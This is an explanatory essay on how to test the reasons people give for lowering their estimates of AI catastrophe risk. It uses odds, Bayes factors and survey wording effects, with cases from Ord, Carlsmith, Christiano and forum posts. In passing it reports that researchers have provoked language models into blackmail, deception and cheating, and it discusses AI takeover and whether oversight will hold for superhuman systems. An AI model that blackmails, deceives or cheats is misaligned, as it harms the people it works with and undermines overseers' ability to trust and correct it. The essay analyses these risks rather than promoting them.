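# Testing the reasons researchers and forecasters gave for lowering their AI risk estimates

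## What a published AI risk estimate is and what can change it

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The term began as shorthand on internet forums about rationality. It reached the newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began publicly warning about the field they had helped to found. People's estimates vary widely. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) contrasts the 99% given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with the effectively zero estimate of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist.

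A published AI risk estimate is a judgement, because there are no past cases from which to calculate it. Since 2023, several researchers and forecasters have published a lower estimate than they held before, or announced that they had become more optimistic, and have explained why in writing. To judge whether their reasons account for the change, a reader has to know what the estimate meant before and after, and what else could have changed it.

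### What the number refers to

"Doom" has no agreed meaning. Some people use it to mean the death of every human. Others include any future in which AI systems hold power and people have permanently lost control of their affairs, even if nobody dies. In some studies, forecasters estimate the chance that at least a tenth of humanity dies. Some estimates have a deadline, such as 2040 or 2100, but many people give none.

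An AI risk estimate can vary greatly with the wording of the outcome. In April 2023, Paul Christiano, who later led research at the US AI Safety Institute, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that a takeover kills most people at 11%. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%, because that estimate also included deaths from other causes, such as more destructive wars, and failures that leave people alive in a permanent dystopia. Any of these could be reported as his p(doom), although the largest is about four times the smallest.

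Some versions also assume that advanced AI gets built. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (Isaac King, 2024) lists several readings of the term: that AI kills us within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, or that we die shortly after someone builds superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities). Suppose a person thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving this century, would have a 20% chance of killing everyone if it did, and is the only danger. With the same beliefs, that person can answer 20% if the question assumes superintelligence arrives and 10% if it doesn't. The deadline can also change the answer. A commenter under *Stop talking about p(doom)* described people who expect today's language models to fall short of AGI but expect AGI itself to be hard to control. They may hold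 a high p(doom) for 2100 and a low one for 2030.

An estimate also depends on what the speaker assumes other people will do. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects to single numbers for this reason. One person may give a high figure because they think the world mostly cannot prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think the world can but won't. News of an international treaty should change the second person's estimate a lot and the first person's hardly at all.

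In a February 2026 survey, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risks, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the range was 5% to 95%. Respondents interpreted the question differently even though it was written out. One, for example, did not count disempowerment if human preferences, on reflection, kept a major influence on the future. The group is also selected, because people who think the risk is small rarely make a career of working on it. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers at large gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question with a 100-year horizon. A person who moves from 25% to 5% has therefore moved from the median of one professional group to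 the median of the other, which is one reason to ask who they work and talk with as well as what evidence they cite.

### Why some estimates fell

In the 2010s the leading AI systems learned by trial and error in games. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program, became superhuman by playing against itself, and it was unclear how anyone would teach such a system what people care about. Language models first learn from a huge amount of human writing, and developers then train them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They turned out to be quite steerable, meaning that people can train or instruct them fairly easily to behave as wanted.

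Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) describes two people who became much less worried about AI risk. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, sharply lowered his estimate of extinction risk in January 2026. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

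Besides steerability, Garriga-Alonso argued that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, because no single new model will give its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else. He gave three grounds for ruling out such an advantage: new models need huge amounts of capital, they improve rather slowly during training, and progress so far has been smooth. This argument is about economics and the pace of development, so it could be right or wrong regardless of how steerable models are.

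The same article reports the main reservation about steerability, which comes from people who work on it. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, said the field was still working "on easy mode" because its models were not yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, had seen basic methods for supervising stronger systems work better than he expected, but still thought much would break once models were far beyond human ability. If they are right, good behaviour in current models is evidence about the easier part of the problem, and how far it should lower someone's risk estimate depends on how much of their worry was about that part.

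### Reasons, causes and explanations written afterwards

Suppose a woman thinks her old car has a one in five chance of breaking down on a long drive. The evening before she leaves, a neighbour laughs at the worry, and she lowers her estimate to about one in fifty. When her brother asks what changed, she says that the garage fitted a new timing belt in March and that the car passed its inspection.

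The belt is a good reason for anyone to lower their estimate, and she should have taken it into account if she hadn't already. But she had known about it since March and had kept saying one in five. The neighbour led her to lower it. The explanation she gave her brother is separate from both the good reason and the actual cause. She put it together when he asked, from true facts that happened to support her new estimate. She may have done this without lying or even noticing.

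A stated reason is a consideration that an author gives in writing as grounds for a new estimate, while a driver is whatever caused the estimate to change, whether or not the author named it. The two often coincide. When they don't, the new estimate may still be right. Rejecting a belief because it has an unflattering origin is the genetic fallacy. The same reasoning would also dismiss estimates that rose, since fashion and fear can raise a p(doom) as easily as comfort can lower one.

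Where the number came from still matters to anyone who wants to learn from it. If her brother cannot inspect the belt himself and has only "one in fifty" to go on, he needs to know whether that figure reflects facts about the car or only the neighbour's good humour. (The neighbour may have driven the same model for ten years, in which case the laugh was some evidence.) Most readers of a published p(doom) are in the brother's position, because they cannot check the author's whole view of AI and take the number partly on trust.

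Field's survey gives some cause to suspect that the beliefs people offer as reasons in this debate cluster with their conclusions. Experts who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to believe that we can always switch a misbehaving AI off and that people overstate catastrophic risk. Those least concerned were the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety research. Someone who holds all these beliefs can offer any one of them as the reason for the rest. But the beliefs also support one another logically, so careful reasoners would tend to hold them together too, and a survey taken at one moment cannot show which belief came first. The sample was also small. Field wrote to 1,090 people and 111 answered, about a tenth of whom worked on safety.

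### Lower risk, or a lower estimate of it

*The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord on threats to humanity's whole future, gave rough probabilities of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years: 1 in 1,000 each for climate change and nuclear war, 1 in 30 for pandemics, and 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human values. Ord returned to these risks in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk of 4 February 2024, and drew a distinction that applies to any revised forecast.

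Ord calls a change in risk causal when our actions brought it about, and evidential when we discovered something about how large the risk already was. His example is climate change, where both kinds of change lowered the risk. The causal change was in emissions, which were heading for somewhere between the two lower of four standard scenarios, well below the worst one. Ord credits this to what people did about the problem. The evidential change came from better estimates of climate sensitivity, which is the warming that would follow if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. For some forty years scientists had been unable to narrow the likely range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C, which left about a 1 in 6 chance of something even higher. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has since narrowed the range to between 2.5°C and 4°C, with a 95% chance that the figure is below 5°C, so the worst values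 turned out to have been unlikely all along.

A p(doom) estimate normally includes a guess about how hard people will try to avert disaster, and Christiano said that his did. Protective action therefore justifies a lower estimate only to the extent that it exceeds what the forecaster expected. Someone who already expected governments to start taking AI seriously has no reason to lower the estimate when they do so at the expected time.

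Ord's talk covers three developments in AI. He thought the shift from game-playing agents to language models had mixed effects. The new systems are not agents by default, and they are trained on so much text that the main difficulty is now making them care about human values rather than informing them about those values. He also thought their abilities might level off near the human range, because they learn from human text. But the models cost so much to build that cautious laboratories had come to depend on large corporations. He called the second development, the race among those corporations, bad. He considered the third good: within about sixteen months, the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips, leading scientists had signed a statement on extinction, and 28 countries and the European Union had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety.

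He gave no new number. He said that the old estimates were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had changed by that much. For AI, he said, there were many changes and "no clear direction". An estimate rounded that coarsely would not show a fall from 10% to 7%.

Ord was still unsure a year later. When Rob Wiblin asked him in a 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours whether the 1 in 10 had gone up or down, he replied, "I'm not sure." He described it as a gift that models imitate human reasoning and are not agents by default. Developers had built them this way because it was easiest, not because it was safer. He thought such accidents of the technology had affected safety more than anyone's attempts to steer it. This doesn't fit neatly into either of his two categories, because the world took a safer path but nobody chose it for safety. To a forecaster, it is still good news.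 Ord weighed it against his worry that companies would cut corners to win the race.

Such accidental advantages can also disappear. When Ord spoke to Wiblin again in July 2026, he counted the readable chain of thought, the reasoning that models write out in ordinary language before they answer, as another unexpected advantage for safety. He thought that research to make this reasoning unreadable could be among the most harmful ever done. He was also impressed by an AI's disproof of a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which weakens the 2024 suggestion that models might stall at the level of the people they imitate. Anyone who lowered an estimate because of that suggestion would now have reason to raise it part of the way back.

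Ord saw much the same evidence about language models as the people who lowered their estimates, but he did not change his own. The evidence therefore does not require a large reduction, and when someone makes one, part of the explanation must be what that person believed before, or something other than the evidence.

### What else can move the number

Authors tend to cite new evidence or new arguments when they change an estimate, and either can justify the change. New evidence is a fact the author did not have, such as a test result. A new argument leads the author to a conclusion they had missed, using facts they already knew. For example, Garriga-Alonso's reasoning about decisive advantages might do this for a reader who already knew what training a model costs.

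Changing the definition of the risk changes the estimate, even if the forecaster's beliefs stay the same. Christiano's 46% and 11%, for example, are estimates for differently defined outcomes. If he had quoted the first one year and the second the next, he would have seemed to become far more hopeful.

Deference means treating other people's opinions as evidence. Hinton said in 2024 that he personally put the existential threat above 50%, but quoted 10 to 20% to take account of people who thought it lower. The higher figure is his inside view, an estimate built from one's own model of the question before adjusting for what others think. The adjustment is reasonable for one person who wants to be right, but it misleads an audience that averages many such figures, because the audience then counts the same few opinions several times. A p(doom) that falls because of deference contains no new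 information about AI.

Social influence can also change an estimate. A person drifts towards the number that their friends or employer find sensible, without judging that those people are likely to be right. *If Anyone Builds It* says that many people in Silicon Valley seem to trade p(doom) figures "a bit like baseball cards", and Field describes an online debate that has begun to turn tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as terms of abuse. Neither source measures how far anyone's estimate has shifted. The pressure can also be upward, because in some circles a high number signals that a person takes the subject seriously.

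An estimate can also change because of the forecaster's mood or because the number is imprecise. Christiano warned that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, and that such changes were usually imprecision and only sometimes new evidence. Going from 33% to 66% multiplies the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by about four. For some people, a published revision of that size could come only from giving the estimate on a different day.

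Impressions of steerability are the hardest driver to separate from evidence, because they are partly based on it. A person who works all day with an obliging assistant is observing something real about how present models behave in ordinary use. Researchers who set out to provoke bad behaviour have seen it, and Transformer mentions blackmail, deception and cheating among the examples. Daily use exposes a person to very little of this, and it can make AI feel safer long before they have asked whether a system cleverer than its supervisors would behave the same way.

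## How to test whether stated reasons could justify a change

Anna, an invented forecaster, lowers her p(doom) from 10% to 3% and publishes three reasons: language models follow instructions well, they refuse harmful requests in ordinary use, and several governments have set up institutes to test them. All three are true and welcome, but the same list could accompany a fall to 9% or 0.1%. To judge whether it supports 3%, a reader needs a way to compare the strength of the reasons with the size of the change.

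### The size test

The comparison is easier in odds than in percentages. A 10% chance of catastrophe leaves a 90% chance of none, so the odds are 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or 0.111. At 3% they are 0.03 ÷ 0.97, or 0.0309. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when evidence comes in, then takes a short form:

*odds after = odds before × Bayes factor*

The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Evidence multiplies the odds by this factor, so a published revision's factor can be found by dividing one estimate's odds by the other's. For Anna, that is 0.111 ÷ 0.0309, or about 3.6. To justify her revision, everything she learned between the two estimates must, taken together, be about 3.6 times more likely if AI turns out safe than if it causes a catastrophe. The size test compares this required factor with what the stated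 reasons could plausibly supply.

Percentage points are a poor guide to it. Each of these falls is seven points:

| Before | After | Odds before | Odds after | Factor required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 1.00 | 0.754 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 3% | 0.111 | 0.0309 | 3.6 |
| 8% | 1% | 0.087 | 0.0101 | 8.6 |
| 7.1% | 0.1% | 0.076 | 0.0010 | 76 |

The test works the same way for increases. Someone who raises their estimate from 3% to 10% after a frightening demonstration needs evidence that is 3.6 times as likely if AI causes a catastrophe as if it doesn't.

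An observation would give a factor of 3.6 if it had a 90% chance of appearing in a world where AI turns out safe and a 25% chance in a world heading for catastrophe. Since no observation can have more than a 100% chance in the safe world, a single observation could justify Anna's whole change only if its chance in the catastrophic world was at most 28%.

Good behaviour in today's models does not easily meet that condition. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that things will look fairly fine until shortly before they go badly wrong. A person who thinks most catastrophes would happen that way might give good behaviour today a 95% chance in the safe world and an 80% chance in the catastrophic one. Good behaviour is then about 1.2 times as likely in the safe world, so seeing it lowers a 10% risk estimate to 8.6%. Someone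 who had expected dangerous systems to misbehave openly from the start could reasonably lower their estimate much more after the same observation.

Several reasons can combine to justify a change. If Anna's three are independent and equally strong, each must lower the odds by a factor of about 1.5, because 1.53 × 1.53 × 1.53 is 3.6. Some people prefer log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because independent pieces of evidence then add instead of multiplying. In base 2, one unit is a doubling or halving of the odds. Anna moved from −3.2 to −5.0, a distance of 1.8 units, so each of her reasons has to account for 0.6 units.

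### Overlapping reasons, missing reasons and old news

Multiplying the factors is correct only if the reasons are independent once we know the outcome. If we knew that AI would turn out safe, learning Anna's first reason should not change how likely her second is. The same should hold if we knew that AI would cause a catastrophe.

Anna's first two reasons fail this condition. A model that has learned to follow instructions well will usually also follow its developer's instruction to refuse certain requests. If these are really one reason, she has only two reasons in total, and each needs a factor of about 1.9 instead of 1.5. For the testing institutes, that could mean a 95% chance that governments would set them up if AI was going to be safe and only a 50% chance if it was not. This is hard to believe, because visible danger is one of the things that prompt governments to act. Her list therefore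 looks doubtful, although it seemed adequate when each reason needed only a factor of 1.5.

Reassuring evidence has to be even stronger to justify a lower estimate if other evidence pointed towards higher risk. People who explain why their estimate fell tend to list what reassured them, but there was usually some bad news in the same months too. Suppose Anna's original 10% came from multiplying a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives this century by a 20% chance that it kills everyone if it does. If rapid progress then raised her chance of arrival to 90%, her p(doom) should have risen to 18% before she counted anything reassuring. To end at 3%, she needs reassuring evidence strong enough to cut her odds of doom by a factor of about seven.

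In the same two-step estimate, a reason that affects only one step has a limited effect on the result. If Anna had become less worried only because she expected superintelligence to come later, her estimate of the chance that it arrives this century would have to fall from 50% to 15% to bring the product down to 3%. That requires evidence about timing with a factor of 5.7, well above the 3.6 calculated from the final numbers.

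A list of reasons is also weaker if it presents old facts as new. If Anna knew about the testing institutes when she last said 10%, her estimate should already have included them, and they cannot lower it again. Once the institutes are removed from the list and the other two reasons are merged, steerability alone has to account for the full 3.6. A familiar fact can still count if a new argument makes it matter, but the explanation should then state that argument.

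### Dividing the credit

Readers often want to know which reason lowered an estimate the most, and authors often tell them. But the answer can depend only on the order in which the author considered the reasons.

Suppose Anna applies three independent reasons of equal strength. The first takes her estimate from 10% to 6.8%, the second to 4.5% and the third to 3%. In percentage points, the first reason seems to account for 46% of the fall and the third for 22%. If she had applied them in reverse order, those two shares would have been swapped. Measuring the fall in log-odds avoids this problem, because equal reasons move the estimate by equal distances on that scale.

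When reasons overlap, the credit each one gets depends on the order in which they are applied, even in log-odds. For example, two reasons might supply factors of 3 and 2 separately but only 3.6 together, instead of the 6 they would supply if they were independent. If the stronger reason comes first, the weaker one contributes only 1.2. If the weaker reason comes first, it contributes its full 2, which leaves 1.8 for the stronger one.

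The Shapley average is a standard way to settle such disputes. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a joint gain among the people who produced it. It averages the value each contributor adds across every possible order in which they could be added. In this example, averaging on the log-odds scale gives the stronger reason a factor of about 2.3 and the weaker one about 1.5, which multiply to the combined factor of 3.6.

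To apply the Shapley average to a published revision, a reader would need the author's estimate under every combination of the reasons, including none and all. Three reasons require eight estimates, and five require 32. Without these numbers, a remark such as "about half of my change came from better alignment results" is an impression that the author might have stated differently after going through the reasons in another order. The Shapley average also divides credit only among the listed reasons. If the neighbour's laugh changed the estimate but isn't on the list, the timing belt and the other listed reasons will still get all the credit.

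### When the estimate moved, and whether it moves back

Stated reasons that pass the size test were sufficient for a change of that size, but they may not have caused it. Experiments on introspection give some reason for caution, since people can be sincerely wrong about what changed their minds. If the reasons fail the test, something the author left out must have caused part of the change.

The timing test checks more directly whether a stated reason caused the change, by comparing when the author learned of it with when the estimate moved. A result published in June cannot explain a fall in April. If the author discussed a fact in print two years ago and still gave an estimate of 10%, that fact is a poor explanation for an estimate of 3% today, unless a new argument has changed its meaning.

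Publication dates can mislead, though, because someone may publish a revision months after changing their mind, and a long essay may present views that developed slowly. A reader therefore needs earlier statements by the same person, which may not exist.

A new event can also give a person little or no new evidence, if they already expected it. Carlsmith gives an example from his own experience. In April 2023 researchers published a paper in which 25 AI agents lived in a simulated town and organised a Valentine's Day party. When he saw the picture of the town, he felt more inclined to think that we live in a computer simulation. But a friend had told him months before that such things were coming, and he had not doubted it. The paper came out just before his view moved, so it passes a simple check of dates, but he had already expected almost everything in it and concluded that his gut reaction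 was a mistake. The timing test should therefore consider how strongly the author had expected the event as well as when it happened.

Some good revisions fail the timing test. In an earlier report, Carlsmith put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, but soon after releasing it he decided this was too low. He had also given a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then, so his 5% implied a risk of only about 8% if it did. When he imagined facing such machines, he expected to be more frightened than an 8% risk would suggest. Nothing had changed in the world, but he had noticed that two of his beliefs conflicted, which is a sound reason to change an estimate in either direction.

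The reversal test checks whether an estimate moves back when a stated reason weakens or disappears. The size test indicates how far it should move. If Anna lowered her estimate from 10% to 3% for three equal reasons, one of which was the governments' institutes, her estimate should rise to about 4.5% if the governments closed them. If all three reasons failed, it should return to 10%.

If a reason for lowering an estimate no longer holds but the estimate stays the same, that suggests the estimate never depended much on that reason. It may also mean that other good news arrived in the meantime, or that the author has not gone back to the question. The test is most informative when authors write down beforehand what would raise their estimate again. Worried people can fail it as easily as hopeful ones. Carlsmith recalls a conversation in 2018 in which someone concerned about AI said they would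 let empirical findings increase their worry but only theoretical arguments reduce it. Someone who followed that rule could never be reassured by an experiment, so their alarm at other experiments would provide little information.

### What a forecaster can expect in advance

A forecaster who is sure that next year's evidence will lower the estimate ought to lower it now. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* derives the general rule from the basic laws of probability. Before looking at the evidence, the average of the estimates one might end up with, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the present estimate:

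*P(doom) = P(doom if the evidence appears) × P(it appears) + P(doom if it does not) × P(it does not)*

This rule gives readers a way to question a stated reason. In the earlier example, the observation had a 90% chance in the safe world and a 25% chance in the catastrophic one. Starting from 10%, Anna should have expected to see it with a probability of 83.5%, and seeing it lowers her estimate to 3%. By the rule, not seeing it should have raised her estimate to 45%. Readers can ask anyone who says that good test results took them from 10% to 3% whether bad results would have taken them to something like 45%. Someone whose estimate would barely have risen after bad results should not have lowered it so far after good ones.

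Readers hear only about the result that occurred. In his essay, Yudkowsky makes this point about witch trials, in which anything the accused said or did counted as proof against her. A single trial showed only that her actual behavior counted as proof, not that the opposite behavior would have counted too. For the same reason, he recommends that scientists write down their predictions before an experiment.

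Under the rule, a rational person can still predict which way they will probably revise, as Carlsmith shows. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open a newspaper with the result, should be 99% sure of becoming slightly more confident. A 1% chance of a very large loss of confidence balances the likely small gain. Similarly, someone who puts p(doom) at 10% thinks AI will probably turn out safe, so they should usually expect the evidence to reassure them a little at a time, with a small chance that it will alarm them a great deal. A series of modest reductions is therefore not in itself a sign of bias.

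Even that pattern has exceptions, and Carlsmith borrows one from Katja Grace, who runs large surveys of AI researchers. You are in a boat on a river, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. You will pass a sign after one mile only if there is no waterfall. You will probably see no sign, and your estimate will then rise to 10%, although you will still expect to survive. For someone who was unsure whether advanced AI would arrive at all, each year of fast progress is like the missing sign. It should have raised their p(doom) unless they also learned something about how likely advanced AI is to be catastrophic.

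The rule also implies, as Carlsmith points out, that nobody should give more than a 1-in-x chance to their estimate growing x times larger. A person at 3%, for example, can give at most a 30% chance to ever reaching 10%. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had suggested a risk of one in five million, though he doubts that making such estimates is a sound method. Someone with that estimate should give at most a 1-in-10,000 chance to ever seeing evidence that raises it to 0.2%. If they reach 1% after trying an impressive new model, they should have thought beforehand that a model that impressive was almost impossible.

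The limit is much looser for falls from a low starting point. Anna, at 10%, could have been up to 93% confident that she would one day be at 3%, as long as the remaining 7% covered outcomes that would convince her of doom. So a sceptic who suddenly becomes worried has more to explain than a mildly worried person who becomes less worried, even when the required Bayes factors are the same.

Rational estimates should also move often. If a p(doom) of 10% changed by one percentage point at a time, up or down with equal chance, it would move 900 times on average before reaching 0% or 100%. A discussion under *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* includes the fair objection that real events need not look like a random walk, since the rule requires only that the expected change be zero. News about AI does arrive unevenly, but a forecaster who says 10% for three years and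 then announces 3% has probably made many small changes without recording them, and the reasons in the announcement may be the ones easiest to remember.

### Falling from a default

Many people first put AI risk at around 10% because they would give roughly that figure for any frightening possibility they could not dismiss. Ben Garfinkel (2022) argued in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* that this can be reasonable, and that such estimates will usually fall if good information arrives.

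Garfinkel uses the example of overpopulation. In the 1960s and 1970s, many serious people thought it might soon threaten human survival, and someone who had just heard of the idea might reasonably have given a 10% chance that it was a major risk. In hindsight, it was not. If 10% is a fair starting point, there is about a 90% chance that a much clearer view of the subject will reduce the worry. This is consistent with the rule about expected evidence, because there is also about a 10% chance that the clearer view will greatly increase the worry.

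Garfinkel used two slot machines to illustrate why people who study existential risk will stay worried about hard subjects and relax about easy ones. Each machine has a 10% chance of always paying out and a 90% chance of never doing so. The first has a model number, so you can call the manufacturer and will most likely learn that it never pays. The second has no markings, so your estimate stays at 10%. Garfinkel thought in 2022 that AI was a very hard subject, where people had to rely on loosely defined concepts, rough analogies and the behaviour of game-playing programs.

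This could explain some of the falls in estimates since then. Language models gave people much more to observe, and a forecaster who started from a default of 10% would most often have lowered that estimate as they learned more. But Garfinkel's argument supports a fall only if the forecaster did learn more about the risk. Somebody who has just grown used to the second slot machine has learned nothing about it and should still say 10%. Learning and habituation both tend to lower an estimate that starts at 10%, so a reader can't tell them apart by the direction of the change and has to look for new information, the equivalent of the telephone call to the manufacturer.

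The starting probability matters more than most of the evidence. One commenter under *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* thought that for about 99 in 100 ideas that provoke an "oh, maybe" reaction, the estimated probability of doom would later drop to 1% or lower. The right starting point would then be about 2%, even if the remaining idea turned out to be certain doom. The same commenter allowed that continued concern among people who had studied a risk could raise the starting point to 10%. Another argued that 50% might not be an unreasonable starting point for a technology more powerful than humans.

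The odds at 50% are 49 times the odds at 2%. Anna's three reasons together had to lower her odds by a factor of 3.6. If she decided that she should have started at 2%, her new 3% would be higher than her corrected starting point. The drop she announced would then come from changing her default, and what she learned about AI would have raised her estimate slightly. If she had started at 50%, her reasons would have had to lower her odds by a factor of 32 to reach 3%. Garfinkel said that evidence and argument can move people only so far from their first impression of a risk like this one, which helps explain why people who read the same papers still disagree so widely.

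### How far answers move with the question

All these tests rely on the two published numbers accurately reflecting what someone believed. Surveys show how much such numbers can change even when beliefs stay the same.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 and asked each of them one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The first was how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The second was the same, except that the cause had to be humans' inability to control advanced AI. The third was the same as the first, but limited to the next 100 years.

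The medians were 5%, 10% and 5%. The second question covers only some of the outcomes in the first, so its median should have been no higher, but it was twice as high, a 2.1-fold increase in the odds. People's preference for round numbers may explain part of that gap, since the means for the same two questions were closer together, at 16.2% and 19.4%, which is about a 1.2-fold increase in the odds.

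The answer format mattered too. Nearly all the respondents also divided 100% among several possible long-run effects of AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst category. The mean for that category was 9%, little more than half the mean for the first extinction question, although the category is at least as broad.

This makes it hard to say whether AI researchers as a group had become less worried. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. But the mean answer to the first extinction question rose from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the mean answer to the second fell only from 20.5% to 19.4%. The median stayed the same on all three questions. Whether researchers seem to have become more optimistic therefore depends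 on which question and which statistic is reported.

Forecasts of dates also depend on how the question is asked, which matters for any p(doom) estimate that covers risk up to a certain date. When Grace and colleagues named a probability and asked for the number of years, the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 17 years. That rose to 34 years when they named the number of years and asked for the probability.

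The most extreme result comes from Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2023 they surveyed college graduates, whose median estimate was a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, before giving their estimate in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 30 million, lower by a factor of about 600,000.

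The second group had both a new answer format and a set of examples, many of them tiny probabilities, and either could have lowered the answers. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to show the same examples to people who answer in percentages, and ordinary examples such as dice and birthdays to people who answer in the 1-in-X form. Members of the public who have never thought about the question may also have no settled belief for a format to distort. Spencer Greenberg's online studies in 2017, which *public opinion about existential risk* describes, suggest this too. The median chance of human extinction within 50 years varied between studies from 0.00001% to 1%, while the mean stayed between 11% and 18%.

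Estimates from researchers who already have a view are probably more stable. In an October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace wrote that, to her knowledge, the 1-in-X effect had been observed only once. She doubted that respondents who answered 5% really had a tiny probability in mind. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, and many respondents gave answers well above 5%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny probability. If examples of rare events corrected inflated estimates, the respondents who had thought longest about AI should have lowered theirs without being prompted, but their estimates were similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest.

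For published revisions by people who know the subject, the 1-in-X result is therefore a reason to distrust comparisons between formats, but it doesn't give a usable margin of error. The wording effect among AI researchers is a better guide to that margin. A slightly different question can produce a change that requires a factor of less than about two, so a change that small hardly needs a reason. This also limits the reversal test, because Anna's expected return from 3% to 4.5% would be too small to distinguish from noise.

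The margin may be wider for one person than for a group, because a group's median smooths out individual fluctuations. Anna's fall requires a factor of 3.6 in odds, which is clearly larger than the effect of wording in the survey. It is slightly smaller than the factor of four between 33% and 66%, the estimates Christiano said he might give on different days.

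## Small reductions reported in forum threads, 2023 and 2024

In late 2023, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do good effectively, asked readers how their views on AI had changed that year. Jay Bailey, a former software engineer from Brisbane who had moved into AI safety, replied that his p(doom) had fallen from around 30% to around 25%. He said the main reason was that GPT-4 had made governments take AI seriously in a way he had not predicted.

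Bailey's estimate fell from 30% to 25%, or from 0.429 to 0.333 in odds, a factor of about 1.3. Changing a survey question's wording can shift the odds by a factor of two, so a fall this small hardly needs a reason. The reason he gave, early government attention, is still strong enough to explain it. Suppose he had thought at the start of the year that governments had a 17% chance of reacting this soon, and that catastrophe was 25% likely if they did and 31% likely if they didn't. His overall estimate would then have been 30%, and it would have dropped to 25% when governments reacted. He only has to believe that early government attention removes about a fifth of the risk.

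He also ruled out some other causes. His timelines (when he expected powerful AI to arrive) had not changed, and the only new GPT-4 ability that really surprised him was handling more than text. He called governments' reaction a double surprise, because GPT-4 was roughly what he had expected but had clearly startled them.

How much such news should change someone's estimate depends on what they expected before. One commenter on LessWrong, a rationality forum where much of the debate on AI risk takes place, argued that people with a high p(doom) had been far too pessimistic about governments before ChatGPT and should change their minds more than they had. The commenter thought this mistake suggested that they trusted their own models of the world too much, which would make their p(doom) suspect as well. If the commenter is right, a reduction by a factor of 1.3 is too small. One of the pessimists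 admitted the error but still thought governments were quite likely to do something actively harmful.

The same news could also raise an estimate. In another exchange in 2023, a commenter had become more hopeful because Hinton and Bengio had spoken out and OpenAI had publicly acknowledged that superintelligence might kill everyone. The commenter now thought it less likely that the big companies would deny the danger and that governments would believe them until it was too late. Someone replied that events were going better than their median prediction too, but their p(doom) had risen because the year had also ruled out the best futures, in which AI stalled below human level or the world handled it exceptionally well.

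Both may have been reasonable. In a hypothetical example, catastrophe has a 5% chance if the world responds superbly, 30% if it muddles through and 55% if it ignores the problem. If events in 2023 showed that the world was muddling through, someone who had given muddling through a 75% chance and neglect 25% would lower their estimate from 36% to 30%. Someone who had given a superb response a 35% chance, muddling through 55% and neglect 10% would raise theirs from 24% to 30%. The hopeful commenter confirmed that the two had differed in this way, having decided by 2021 that the best futures were very unlikely.

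### Governments or well-behaved models

Bailey also said in his reply that the behaviour of language models had left him less worried about misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that nobody intended) over the next five years and more worried about misuse, because the models did not act much like agents unless someone induced them to. Perhaps a year of using well-behaved models lowered his estimate, and governments were the reason that came to mind when he explained it.

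The details of the reply count somewhat against this. Model behaviour shifted his worry from one danger to another, so it could have left his total estimate almost unchanged. His remark covered only five years, while his p(doom) had no deadline. He also expected some of the reassurance to be temporary, because he attributed GPT-4's clumsiness as an agent to a lack of ability that he thought developers would fix within one or two model generations.

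Still, "mainly" allows for both reasons. Measured in log-odds, government attention accounted for most of the change if it alone would have lowered Bailey's estimate from 30% to anything below 27.4%, and steerability could have accounted for the rest. An estimate from April 2023 would help to separate them, though few people keep such records for a change of five points. By then people had been using ChatGPT for months and GPT-4 for weeks, but most of the visible government response came later. The models would therefore be the better explanation if Bailey had said 26% in April, and governments would be if he had still said 30%.

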